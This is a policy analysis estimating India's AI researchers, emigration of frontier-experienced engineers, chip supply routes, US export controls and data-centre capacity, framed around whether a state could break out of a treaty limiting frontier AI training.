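Nobody has published a count of people in India with experience building frontier AI. The closest substitute is a list by Zeki Data (2025) of the 2,000 people worldwide who do the most "boundary-pushing" research and engineering. The firm chose that cutoff, and many people on such a list will never have trained a large language model.

As a rough guess, India would have about 150 of the top 2,000 if its share matched its 7.7 per cent of Zeki's 658,000 people, and about 80 if it matched its share of the most-cited papers. The number with frontier experience might well be lower than either figure, because people mostly get that experience at a handful of companies that do their largest training runs outside India. Exceptions include staff at Google DeepMind's Bangalore office who have worked on its Gemini models.

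Having worked at an AI company is not enough to show that someone could train a large model. Business Today's *Former OpenAI executive returns to India* (2026) reports that Anadkat, who had spent nearly four years at OpenAI, had returned and was hinting at a new AI venture. A Shyamal Anadkat is among the roughly 280 people credited in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). But that report credits people for evaluation, legal work and deployment as well as training, so neither his employer nor his inclusion in the list shows that he could run a training job.

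A larger group in India has trained models from scratch, though not at the frontier. The IndiaAI Mission supports 20 model-building proposals, including Sarvam's, and its teams have begun to release models, such as the Chariot-1 series (Lan, 2026, *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*). If each team has 20 to 50 technical staff, which is a guess, the 20 teams employ 400 to 1,000 of them. A government planning a breakout would recruit from these teams first, because they have already dealt with Indian providers and clusters and with failed runs, which most of the 50,460 have not.

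### How many people a breakout needs

Model reports usually credit everyone involved, so the number of names is a fair upper limit on team size. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) names about 200 people. Roughly 150 are listed under research and engineering, and the others worked on data annotation, business and compliance. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) names more than 500. Some of these people worked on the model for only a few weeks, but the lists omit anyone who built the company's earlier software and then left.

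The minimum team is far smaller if its members already have the software and know that the method works. In a discussion that OpenAI published in April 2025, OpenAI researcher Alex Paino guessed that five to ten of the company's staff could retrain GPT-4. GPT-4 took about twice the compute of target B (matching the best open-weight models), so a small team can carry out a run of that size. Working out how to get a good model from the run and building the tools take a large team.

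Training a large model takes both researchers and systems engineers. Researchers choose the model's design, the mix of training text and the settings of the run, mostly by doing small experiments and predicting what will happen at larger scale. Systems engineers write the software that divides the model among thousands of chips, and keep training going when chips fail. The GPT-4 report has separate headings for cluster scaling, distributed training infrastructure, hardware correctness and "training run babysitting".

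Meta's Llama 3 training run shows why engineers need to monitor large runs closely. The run used up to 16,384 H100s, and over one 54-day period it was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times, or about once every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. Meta's engineers had to intervene heavily only three times, because people had already built software to automate much of the recovery.

If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, Meta's rate shows roughly how much harder the engineering becomes from one target to the next. The team sizes in the table are rough judgements based on the author lists.

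| Target | H100s for a 90-day run | Expected interruptions | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a model over the draft treaty's limit | 325 | one a week | 10 to 30 |
| B: a match for the best open-weight models | 3,250 | three every two days | 150 to 300 |
| C: a match for the leading laboratories | 325,000 | one every nine minutes | 500 or more |

Newer chips would make interruptions less frequent for target C, because fewer chips could do the same work. If each chip were 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and equally reliable, interruptions would come about every 23 minutes. That would still be too often for a team that restarted its runs by hand.

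Target A doesn't require a good model, so a few competent engineers could follow published recipes and restart the run on the rare occasions it stopped. Target B does require one, and DeepSeek is the natural comparison because V3 was among the best open-weight models of its time. All of these author lists predate today's coding agents, which can do part of the engineering, so a team could probably be somewhat smaller now.

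India has more than enough researchers by these standards. Its 9,300 authors and inventors with doctorates outnumber DeepSeek's technical team by about 60 to 1. If only one in twenty of them works on something close to language models, that still leaves 465, enough for target B and nearly enough for target C.

People with frontier experience are the scarce group, and among them systems engineers are probably scarcer than researchers. A researcher can learn much from the reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published and can test ideas on a few dozen chips, but an engineer has to run a cluster of 10,000 chips to learn how it fails. Sarvam received the largest known grant of Indian public compute, 4,096 H100s, so few engineers in India can have had much practice with larger clusters. Some who have had that practice work for the cloud providers that own the chips.

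The shortage need not be permanent. DeepSeek was founded in 2023, hired mainly young graduates of Chinese universities and released V3 at the end of 2024. Its staff got their frontier experience by building the model. This is the best argument that a state can manage without experienced people, but the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had already been running its own cluster of thousands of GPUs for years. An Indian team without that background would probably take longer. For target B, it needs perhaps 10 to 20 people who have done the work before, alongside 150 who have not. India may well have that many experienced people at home. Many more Indians with this experience live abroad, and Zeki's count doesn't include them because it covers only people in India.

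### Researchers per 1,000 chips

The number of AI authors and inventors per 1,000 H100-equivalents measures the imbalance between India's people and its chips. India's ratio uses the roughly 30,000 H100-equivalents that providers have onboarded for the IndiaAI Mission. The US ratio uses an estimate of about 12.8 million, which is three-quarters of Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million. Three-quarters is the American share of cluster performance in Epoch AI's data from May 2025.

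| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI authors and inventors | 50,460 | 220,520 |
| H100-equivalents | about 30,000 | about 12.8 million |
| Authors and inventors per 1,000 H100-equivalents | about 1,700 | about 17 |

India has about 100 times as many researchers per chip as the United States. The United States has 4.4 times as many researchers as India but more than 400 times as many H100-equivalents, so nearly all of the difference comes from chips. A high ratio is therefore mainly a sign of too few chips, and a country's ratio would rise if it lost some of the chips it has.

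Both chip figures are uncertain. India's leaves out private chips, and the American one assumes that a share measured on large clusters holds for all chips. Most American chips are also used to serve customers, so an American researcher has access to far fewer than the ratio implies. But these errors are too small to close the gap. Counting only people with doctorates, and doubling India's chips to allow for the doubtful estimate of its private stock, still leaves India with about 22 times as many researchers per chip as the United States. India easily counts as talent-rich by the definition used here, with 7.7 per cent of Zeki's researchers outside China and less than 0.2 per cent of the world's chips.

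However, the ratio is a poor guide to how many chips a breakout team would have. India's public pool has only 0.6 of an H100 for each of the country's authors and inventors, but if the government gave all 30,000 H100-equivalents to a technical team the size of DeepSeek's, each member would have 200. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s (a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China), or about 14 per member.

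## Correcting the headcount for emigration

India's headcount of 50,460 authors and inventors covers people who live in the country, so it already excludes those who have left. India loses more AI researchers to other countries than it gains, but subtracting that loss from the headcount would count it twice.

A proportionate share of the people with frontier experience would give India about 150, but this overstates how many are in the country because the most accomplished researchers are the most likely to leave. Allowing for this, the number is probably closer to 50. It is also unclear how many of those abroad would return if their government asked.

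### The yearly outflow

Stanford HAI puts India's net flow of AI authors and inventors at −16.9 in 2025, the largest outflow among the 21 countries in its data, followed by Canada's at −7.1. India's net loss was about 200 people. ThePrint reported the −16.9 without a unit, so a reader could mistake it for a percentage and conclude that India had lost a sixth of its AI researchers in one year.

The chart's label mentions only a 12-month rolling average. The appendix explains that Zeki smooths the figures this way because people are slow to update their profiles after changing jobs, but it doesn't name the unit either. The numbers settle the matter. The chart prints India's value as −16.92, which is −203 divided by 12. Canada's −7.08 is −85 divided by 12, Germany's −2.42 is −29 divided by 12, and all the other countries' values are whole twelfths too. Only 12 of the 100 possible two-digit endings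 are twelfths, so this is no coincidence. Each value must be a whole number of people, summed over a year and divided by 12:

16.92 people a month × 12 ≈ 203 people a year

203 ÷ 50,460 ≈ 0.4 per cent of the pool

Another Zeki figure fits this reading. Quinn's *Is America Losing Its Edge In the Global Race for AI Talent?* reports that more than 10,000 of India's top AI people moved to the United States in five years, or about 2,000 a year. A loss of 16.9 per cent would mean 8,500 people in 2025 alone, when the number of AI researchers moving to the United States from all countries fell by 80 per cent.

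The true loss may be somewhat above 0.4 per cent. Zeki assumes that people still live at their last known address until their profiles show otherwise, so some of the 50,460 have probably already left. A net figure also doesn't show whether the people who leave are more experienced than those who arrive.

India's outflow was relatively low in 2025. The chart's scale for India extends to −350 a month, so the outflow probably peaked at around 300 a month, which would be 3,600 people a year, or 7 per cent of today's pool. India could lose people at that rate again if the United States became as welcoming as it used to be.

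The loss is also modest among the much larger group who list AI skills on LinkedIn. *India tops in AI hiring but trails in talent retention* reports a score of −1.55 for India in the 2025 edition of Stanford's index. LinkedIn calculates this score per 10,000 members, so with 160 million members India would have lost about 25,000 people in a year, or 1.5 per cent of the 1.6 million with AI skills. India had fewer members at the time, so the true number was a little lower.

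The numbers are far larger for highly skilled workers of every kind. About 357,000 left India in 2025 and 132,000 arrived, according to the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) report *Global Mobility Has Slowed, but the Race for AI Talent Has Not* (2026). BCG counts anyone with at least a bachelor's degree, so most of these people don't work in AI. The figures are more useful as evidence of how many emigrants return. The largest groups of arrivals came from the United States, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Canada, so BCG infers that they were mainly Indians coming home. If so, more than one skilled Indian returns for every three who leave.

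People with AI skills also return. BCG ranks India among the top three destinations for the 315,000 who moved between countries in 2025, which implies that 6 or 7 per cent of them, or about 20,000 people, moved to India. But one listed skill, such as data science, is enough to be counted, and very few of the 20,000 will have trained a large model.

### Indians already abroad

The yearly flow is small, but many people left in earlier years. Quinn, citing Zeki's 2025 report, writes that 44 per cent of India's top AI talent lives overseas. If the 50,460 at home are the other 56 per cent, about 40,000 are abroad. At the 2025 rate, it would have taken nearly 200 years for that many to leave. The 40,000 is rough because Zeki used a different threshold in its 2025 report than in the data it gave Stanford.

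A looser definition gives a larger diaspora. BCG's *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025) lists ten universities whose graduates with AI skills are especially likely to work abroad. Seven are Indian and account for about 70,700 people, led by Jawaharlal Nehru Technological University with 17,766. None of the seven is among the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs), the country's most selective engineering schools, so emigration is common well beyond the elite.

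The most important part of this diaspora is in the United States. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) uses professional profiles to track 1.6 million technical AI workers, and treats the country of a worker's first degree as their country of origin. Between April 2024 and September 2025, the Indian-trained share of the AI workforce rose from 15.6 to 19.0 per cent in the United States. It reached 33.4 per cent in the United Arab Emirates and 29.8 per cent in Ireland.

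The rise in the Indian share in the United States is weak evidence that Indian researchers are leaving India faster. The share rose while fewer researchers were moving to the United States, but the two figures cover different groups. A share can also rise because others leave, and the Chinese-trained share fell from 10.6 to 7.7 per cent over the same period. In addition, people who arrived as students years ago are still moving into AI jobs.

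### Who leaves

The more accomplished a group of researchers is, the fewer of its Indian members work in India. The best evidence comes from MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, which traced the careers of people with papers at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes its first sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 conference, which accepted about one paper in five. Of these researchers, 59 per cent were at American institutions, and 11 per cent of that group, or about 44 people, had taken their first degree in India.

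*The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025) reports that nearly all the Indian researchers in the 2019 data had gone abroad. By 2022, almost 20 per cent had stayed. IndiaAI, the government's AI website, cites the 2019 study as finding that 12 per cent of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in India and that none of them worked there. This must refer to a smaller elite within the sample, because India ranks second to the United States in that group, whereas China ranks first in the full sample.

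| Group of Indian origin | Share working abroad | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and inventors of AI work | 44% | 2025 |
| Authors at a leading conference | just over 80% | 2022 |
| Authors at a leading conference | nearly all | 2019 |
| The most elite conference authors | all | 2019 |

These percentages come from small samples, so a few people could change them a lot. They may also overstate the loss. Sheehan and Zhuang classify institutions by where they are headquartered, and if the Indian figures work the same way, a researcher at Google's Bangalore office counts as working in the United States. That person is in India and might be available for a breakout.

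India kept a larger fraction of its top researchers in 2022 than in 2019, which is encouraging, though MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* also found that India's share of the world's top researchers by origin had declined.

Suri describes the usual route out as a first degree in India, probably at an IIT, then graduate study in the United States or Europe, and then a job there. People who want to train large models have a further reason to leave, because chips are scarce in India and the largest training runs happen elsewhere. India therefore loses experienced people partly because it lacks compute, and a state that acquired a large cluster would find it easier to keep them.

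The same data allow a better guess at how many people in India have frontier experience. The earlier guess of 150 was based on the assumption that India's researchers are as likely as other countries' researchers to be on Zeki's list of the top 2,000, but the table shows they are not.

Suppose instead that two-thirds of the 2,000 work in the United States, roughly the American share of MacroPolo's sample once Chinese institutions are left out. If 11 to 19 per cent of them trained in India, about 150 to 250 of the 2,000 are Indians working there. If those people are 80 per cent of all the Indians on the list, another 37 to 63 are in India. Adding Indians in Britain or Canada would raise both numbers a little. About 50 at home and 200 abroad is a reasonable central guess, though it shares the weaknesses of Zeki's list.

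### Whether they would come back

A breakout team needs 10 to 20 experienced people, so the two hundred abroad would be a great help, but the best evidence suggests that few would come. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample who were at American institutions. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions in 2025, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

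These researchers stayed in the United States through six years of unusual pressure to leave. The American government restricted student visas, prosecuted several Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed, and barred travellers from China during the pandemic. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent felt that the American government had racially profiled them. China also gave researchers a reason to return, because it had companies training models close to the best in the world. India has no such companies, so its emigrants might well return at a lower rate.

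Lower pay would also discourage people from returning under normal conditions. Pal and colleagues give a median salary of $12,000 for software professionals in the Indian state of Karnataka, against $131,450 in the United States. But a government planning a breakout could pay more. Paying twenty people $5 million a year each would cost $100 million a year, about the price of the chips for target B (a match for the best open-weight models). It would be harder to persuade people with houses and children in California to join a project that might make them criminals in the country where they live.

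Even if few emigrants return, those few can do a great deal. One of the ten who went back to China was Yang Zhilin, who had studied for a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in 2023. The estimate for target B is based on Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. Yang needed investors, staff and a lot of chips, all of which China could supply.

China has also tried to directly recruit Chinese scientists working abroad. Its best-known scheme, the Thousand Talents Plan, began in 2008 and offered returnees large bonuses and generous research funding. By most accounts it attracted good scientists more easily than the very best, and many participants kept their foreign posts and came for only part of the year. The FBI came to treat participation as a warning sign.

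Pal and colleagues think Beijing's efforts to attract talent are now working. They cite a 75 per cent increase in departures from the United States among scientists of Chinese descent after 2018, when the American government began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. They also found that the Chinese-trained share of AI workers had fallen in every major destination they studied.

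This can be reconciled with the 87 who stayed, because a share can also fall when fewer young people arrive, and Sheehan and Zhuang see signs of that. Chinese institutions employed 11 per cent of the top researchers in the 2019 sample and 28 per cent in 2022. China gained mostly by keeping its graduates at home, and much less by recalling people who had settled abroad.

India may be at the start of a similar change. In September 2025 the American government announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, the main route by which foreign engineers take jobs in the United States. It also proposed fixed limits on how long foreign students could stay, which could stop many of them from working there after they graduate. Pal and colleagues report that arrivals of Indian students fell by 46 per cent in a year. According to Stanford HAI, the net inflow of AI authors and inventors to the United States fell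 from a peak of 325 a month in 2022 to 26 a month in 2025.

Zeki Data predicted in April 2025 that India would change that year from a provider of top AI talent to a consumer. Zeki expected fewer people to move to the United States because of cuts to American science funding, less hiring by large companies, and other countries' efforts to build their own AI, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025). The forecast was wrong about 2025, when Zeki's own data still showed India with the largest net outflow of any country covered. It may only have been early, since Stanford HAI describes India as "transitioning from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent", and a net loss of 17 people a month is close to zero.

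But visa restrictions mostly affect people who haven't left yet. They will give India more promising graduates, of whom it already has many, and very few people who have run a large cluster. In the long run they could even reduce the number of Indians, at home or abroad, who have that experience, since fewer will get into the laboratories where people learn this work.

Restrictions could push out some experienced people too. American law caps each country's share of employment-based green cards, so many Indians with good jobs spend over a decade on temporary visas, which makes them easier to force out than citizens. Engineers who lose their visas might not return to India, because they could choose Munich, Dublin or Dubai over Bangalore. Indian student enrolment in Germany rose by nearly 20 per cent as fewer Indians went to the United States, and a trade agreement between India and the European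 Union in January 2026 came with a framework to make it easier for Indian professionals to move there.

Some earlier examples of return are more dramatic. The American government held the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen under partial house arrest for five years before he went back to China in 1955 and led its missile programme. China launched its first home-built ballistic missile, a copy of a Soviet one, in 1960. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan left the Netherlands for Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs from the uranium enrichment company Urenco, and he knew who sold the parts. About ten years later, Pakistan could probably build a nuclear bomb.

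Both cases show how much one returning expert can contribute to a weapons programme, but they are poor evidence of how often experts return and succeed, because people remember the ones who did. The two men also depended on foreign hardware or designs. An Indian engineer returning from OpenAI would know how to use 10,000 chips, but India would still need to obtain them.

### Help from Indians who stay abroad

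Emigrants can help India without coming home. They invest in Indian start-ups, write papers with former colleagues, and persuade their employers to open offices in India. Pal and colleagues count more than 880 offices of foreign companies in Bangalore alone, and the people who work in them learn how large technology companies operate. Suri cites a promise by Satya Nadella, the Indian-born head of Microsoft, to train 10 million people in essential AI skills. On this view, a count of who lives where understates what India gets from its diaspora.

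This is a good argument about ordinary economic development, but a breakout would cut off much of the help. An American company would have to choose between its Indian office and its standing with its own government, and would probably give up the office. Investors would face the same choice. The most valuable knowledge, such as how to keep a very large training run going, belongs to a few employers that already guard it closely. Nadella's trainees will mostly learn to use AI, a skill a breakout team hardly needs.

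However, somebody who spent five years at Google's Bangalore office would still have that experience if the office closed. Private advice is also hard to stop. An engineer in California could answer a friend's questions about a failing training run by encrypted message without anyone else knowing. This might save a team weeks, although it would help less than having the engineer there every day.

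A recall would be much easier to notice. If 20 senior people left a handful of American laboratories for India within a few months, their colleagues would talk about it, even if each person gave a plausible reason for leaving. Data companies such as Zeki would also pick up the change, but only after people had updated their profiles, and anyone joining a secret project would have good reason not to. A careful government would bring people back slowly under an ordinary scheme for attracting talent, before it had decided whether to attempt a breakout. Suri recommends a similar scheme for peaceful reasons, with four to six research centres that offer globally competitive salaries and are staffed partly by Indians now working in the United States and Europe. Nobody could treat such a scheme as a sign of a breakout, but its staff would already be in India if the government later wanted one.

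### Low, middle and high adjustments

Emigration affects the number of researchers and the number of experienced people very differently, so each number needs its own adjustment. Both adjustments cover a breakout of about two years.

| | Before adjustment | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors and inventors | 50,460 | × 0.86 = 43,000 | × 0.99 = 50,000 | × 1.08 = 54,000 |
| People with frontier experience | 150 | × 0.2 = 30 | × 0.4 = 60 | × 0.7 = 105 |

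The low case assumes that the outflow of authors and inventors returns to 300 a month, and the middle case assumes that it stays at its 2025 level. The high case assumes that net emigration is zero and that a tenth of the 40,000 abroad come home. Even in the low case, India would still have far more researchers than a team for target B needs.

The low case starts with 37 people with frontier experience already in India, the bottom of the range, and assumes that a fifth of them leave or refuse to take part. The middle case starts with 50 at home and adds 10 returnees, or 5 per cent of the 200 abroad. That is slightly higher than the Chinese rate of about 3 per cent over two years, because the government would be trying hard to bring people back. The high case starts with 63 at home and assumes that one in six of the 250 abroad returns. That is about the highest return rate consistent with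 a sample in which ten of 100 people returned, and the United States would probably have to be driving people out for it to happen within two years.

For target B, a team with 15 experienced people would need to recruit half of those available in the low case, a quarter in the middle case and a seventh in the high case. Recruiting half would be difficult because many of them work for foreign companies and some would not want to work on a government project. Recruiting a quarter is plausible for a government that offers very high pay and the largest cluster in the country.

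Target C, matching the leading laboratories, requires a technical staff of at least 500. If a tenth of them had to be experienced, India would need 50 experienced people, which is more than it has in the low case and nearly all it has in the middle case. In the high case, India would still need about half of its experienced people, and they would have to learn to run a cluster far larger than any India has had.

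## Estimating how fast more compute could be obtained

India already has enough chips for the final training runs of targets A and B. The 4,096 H100s that the IndiaAI Mission lent to Sarvam could finish the run for target B in about 71 days. A breakout team would want more chips for the experiments before the final run. For target C (matching the leading laboratories), the team would need about 16 times the 20,000 H100-equivalents that the mission's providers have probably installed.

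A government that wants more compute can import chips, rent them abroad, use foreign-owned data centres on its own soil or make its own chips. Foreigners can block all four routes, and can block the fastest ones within days.

| Route | Time until the chips are usable | Ceiling, in H100-equivalents | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importing chips | 4 to 7 months if a building is ready | About 100,000 a year at the pace of the largest recent Indian order | The American government and the sellers |
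| Renting abroad | Days to weeks | Whatever providers have free, probably thousands | The provider and its government |
| Using foreign-owned data centres in India | Days as a customer, unknown after a seizure | About 900,000 once Google's planned site is full, around 2030 | The owner and its government |
| Making chips at home | At least five years | None before then | The makers of chip machinery and fast memory, and their governments |

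### American export rules for India

As of late 2026, a seller needs no American licence to ship Nvidia's best chips to an ordinary Indian company, though India came close to facing much tighter limits on buying them.

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system that sorted countries into three tiers, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes. India was in the middle tier, one of more than 120 countries with a national cap, according to Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. Each could import chips with a combined "total processing performance" (TPP) of 790 million through 2027. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

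989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

Operators with special approval could have exceeded the cap. Without that approval, the cap would have covered India's current public pool but less than a sixth of the chips that target C needs.

The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The administration promised a replacement, which took 18 months.

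The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, formally repealed the old rule and replaced it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports.

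The rule also restores licence requirements for three older lists of countries, Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). D:5 covers countries under an American arms embargo, including China. India is on none of these lists. The United States removed it from D:4, the missile-technology group, in 2011 and moved it to a group made up mostly of close allies in 2018. Chinese-owned companies in India are the main exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that sellers need a licence to supply any company with a parent in a D:5 country, wherever the company is located.

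In practice, the November rule tightened controls on five countries and on data centres that serve Chinese companies, and did not change India's access to chips. Gayed calls it one of the largest deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy, but that is true only on paper, because nobody had ever enforced the caps it removed.

However, the Secretary of Commerce can add India, or any other country, to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The government released the November rule only days before it took effect and gave exporters 30 days, subject to conditions, to complete shipments already on their way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council produced the bureau's rule,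 so the White House could presumably have India added quickly.

The rule would be hard to avoid by buying from non-American suppliers, because it keeps an older provision that applies American controls to chips made anywhere in the world with American technology. That covers practically every advanced accelerator except China's own, and Chinese companies want all of those they can get.

The United States imposed sanctions on India after its nuclear tests in May 1998 and, that November, restricted exports to a long list of Indian laboratories and companies. A government that had just broken an AI agreement could expect measures at least as severe.

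### What India and the United States have promised each other

India and the United States have signed several friendly but vague documents on AI since the start of 2026. Press Information Bureau's *United States India Joint Statement* (2026), from February, commits them to "significantly increase trade in technology products", including GPUs, but sets no quantity for GPUs. Later that month, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that aims to secure AI supply chains, and signed an "AI Opportunity Partnership" with the United States, according to Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition, signs joint statement on AI partnership* (2026).

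In November India signed a further declaration, under which members will draw up a joint list of critical technologies that need more protection, according to Business Standard's *India signs US-led Pax Silica declaration to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The new export rule came out the same week and did not name India. The timing may be a coincidence, but good relations with Washington probably help keep India from being named.

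None of this would last through a breakout, but it makes it easier for Indian companies to buy chips in the years before one. In March 2026, the Carnegie Endowment called raw computing power India's main bottleneck, and the American government currently has commercial reasons to help India get more of it.

Cromer (2026), in *U.S. Export Control Unpredictability Is Testing the Limits...*, argues that India has begun to hedge against dependence on American technology because Washington is moving away from fixed export rules. A country that fears a sudden cut-off has a peaceful reason to buy chips early and keep spares, but other states would struggle to distinguish this stockpiling from preparation for a breakout.

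### Queues and prices

The world produces enough AI chips to meet targets B and C. Epoch AI forecasts that companies will buy between 20 and 40 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Target C needs 325,000, which is three to six days of those sales, and target B needs 3,250, which is about an hour of them.

A buyer still has to wait for delivery, because the largest American companies reserve much of Nvidia's production far in advance. The wait varies with demand. For H100s, it was up to 11 months in 2023 but only three or four months by early 2024. It may be unusually short now, because sellers who had been supplying data centres with Chinese customers are looking for new buyers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers seek buyers after US tightens China remote-access rules* (2026).

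The best evidence on price and speed for an Indian buyer comes from Yotta, the company that supplied Sarvam's chips. In February 2026 Yotta said it would spend more than $2 billion on a cluster of 20,736 Nvidia B300 GPUs and open it by August. At about 2.3 H100-equivalents each, the cluster would be equal to 48,000 H100s:

$2 billion ÷ 48,000 ≈ $42,000 per H100-equivalent

That is a third more than the $31,000 chip price used earlier, which seems about right, since Yotta also has to pay for networks and cooling. The plan allowed six months from announcement to opening, though Yotta had probably begun talking to Nvidia well before announcing it.

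Yotta's earlier forecasts were too optimistic. In late 2023 it expected to have 16,384 H100s by the middle of 2024. When the IndiaAI Mission asked for bids that autumn, Yotta offered 9,216 GPUs of all kinds, more than any other bidder. It may have kept some back for other customers, but more likely it had bought fewer than it planned. Indian providers have little reason to hurry to buy more while many of the chips they own are idle.

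### Renting abroad

Renting is the quickest way to get more compute, because someone else has already bought the chips and built the data centre. A 90-day run for target B takes about 7 million GPU-hours on H100s. Renting at $2 to $3 per GPU-hour would cost $14 million to $21 million, while buying an equivalent cluster at Yotta's price would cost about $136 million.

In 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security advised that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not legally import a chip could therefore use the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. The November rule narrows this gap by requiring sellers to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP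 to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

The threshold was drafted with China in mind and does not affect Indian companies, but it is a useful guide to what a renter could do if Washington ever applied the same rule to India. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, which could reach target A in 39 days but would need 386 days to reach target B, well over the nine months allowed for a single run.

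A provider can end a rental at any time, and it knows who is paying, roughly how many chips they use and for how long. A training run that occupies 3,000 chips for three months looks quite different from the chip use of a business answering customers' questions. If the provider cut off a training run, the state might still keep some of the work, because developers save a model's parameters at regular intervals during training and the state might have copied them home. It would still need its own chips to finish the run.

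Renting enough compute for target C is close to impossible without the provider's full cooperation. Very few companies have 325,000 H100-equivalents in one place. Most of these companies are American, and they either use the chips themselves or rent them to leading AI laboratories for years at a time.

### Buildings and installation

A state that buys chips also needs a data centre to house them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months and that the fastest plan for a gigawatt site allows 12 months. Finke uses these figures to recommend a notice period for leaving a treaty, based on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty has just acquired enough chips and is starting to build.

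Four months is a record, so it is not a sensible estimate for other projects. xAI took about that long, 122 days, to build its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024. It used an empty factory, brought in gas turbines because the grid connection was too small, and got priority from Nvidia. India's government could do the first two, but it could not count on the same priority from Nvidia.

Installing delivered chips takes less time than building a data centre. xAI has said it began training 19 days after the first racks arrived. A less practised team may take longer to lay cables, test every machine and replace the faulty ones, so three weeks to three months is a reasonable range. The IndiaAI Mission gave its providers six months, but that also had to cover ordering and shipping.

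Builders can work while the chips are on order, so the total time for an import is

*T* = max(*q*, *b*) + *i*

where *q* is the wait for delivery, *b* the time to prepare a building and *i* the time to install the chips. For target B, *b* is close to zero, since the 4 megawatts it needs would fit in an existing Indian data centre. With *q* at three or four months and *i* at one to three, the total is four to seven months. For target C, the building takes longest. With *b* at 12 months and *i* at three, the chips would be ready after 15 months, and that assumes India matches the fastest plan in the world.

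### Planned data centres in India

Indian and foreign companies have announced sites that would have far more compute than the IndiaAI Mission. The table converts their power into H100-equivalents at 1.1 kilowatts each, on the generous assumption that they will use all of it for AI.

| Project | Announced size | Stage | H100-equivalents if full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yotta, near Delhi | 20,736 B300 GPUs | Announced February 2026, due by August 2026 | 48,000 |
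| Reliance, Jamnagar | Several gigawatts | Under construction, with the first 120 MW due in the second half of 2026 | 109,000 in the first 120 MW |
| Tata Consultancy Services, with OpenAI as a customer | 100 MW, with an option to reach 1 GW | Agreed February 2026 | 91,000 in the first 100 MW |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | 1 GW | Announced October 2025, with spending spread over five years | 909,000 |

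*India, US to ramp up trade in GPUs and data centre infrastructure* (Aryan, 2026) gives the size of Google's project and its $15 billion cost. The other entries come from the companies' own announcements, which are poor evidence of how many chips they will obtain. In September 2023, Reliance and Nvidia first spoke of AI data centres that would grow to 2,000 megawatts. Three years later, Reliance's target for the end of 2026 was 6 per cent of that.

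Even so, completing a small part of these plans would greatly expand what India could train. Yotta's cluster alone would have more computing power than all the chips onboarded for the IndiaAI Mission, and its chips would be in one place. If it opened on time, India could already have used it to train a model that matches the best open-weight models, which would take about a week. If Reliance filled its first 120 megawatts with AI chips, it could complete a training run for target C in just under nine months.

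In a breakout, the first 120 megawatts of Reliance's site would be more useful than Google's whole gigawatt because an Indian company owns the site. But some Indian-owned capacity has foreign tenants. Nvidia has agreed to rent part of Yotta's new cluster for four years in a deal worth over $1 billion, so it would notice at once if the Indian government took over the whole cluster.

### Electricity, cooling and money

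India generates more than enough electricity for any of the three targets. Its power stations had a combined capacity of over 500 gigawatts in late 2025, and peak demand reached a record 250 gigawatts in May 2024. Target C needs 0.36 gigawatts, or about 0.14 per cent of that peak.

Getting 360 megawatts to one building is the hard part, because new high-voltage lines and large transformers can take two years or more. A government in a hurry could build next to a factory that already has the power. Vedanta's aluminium smelter at Jharsuguda, in the eastern state of Odisha, makes about 1.75 million tonnes a year at roughly 14 megawatt-hours a tonne, so it draws around 2.8 gigawatts. About an eighth of that would be enough for target C. Diverting it would reduce aluminium output, which Vedanta would object to and aluminium traders would soon notice.

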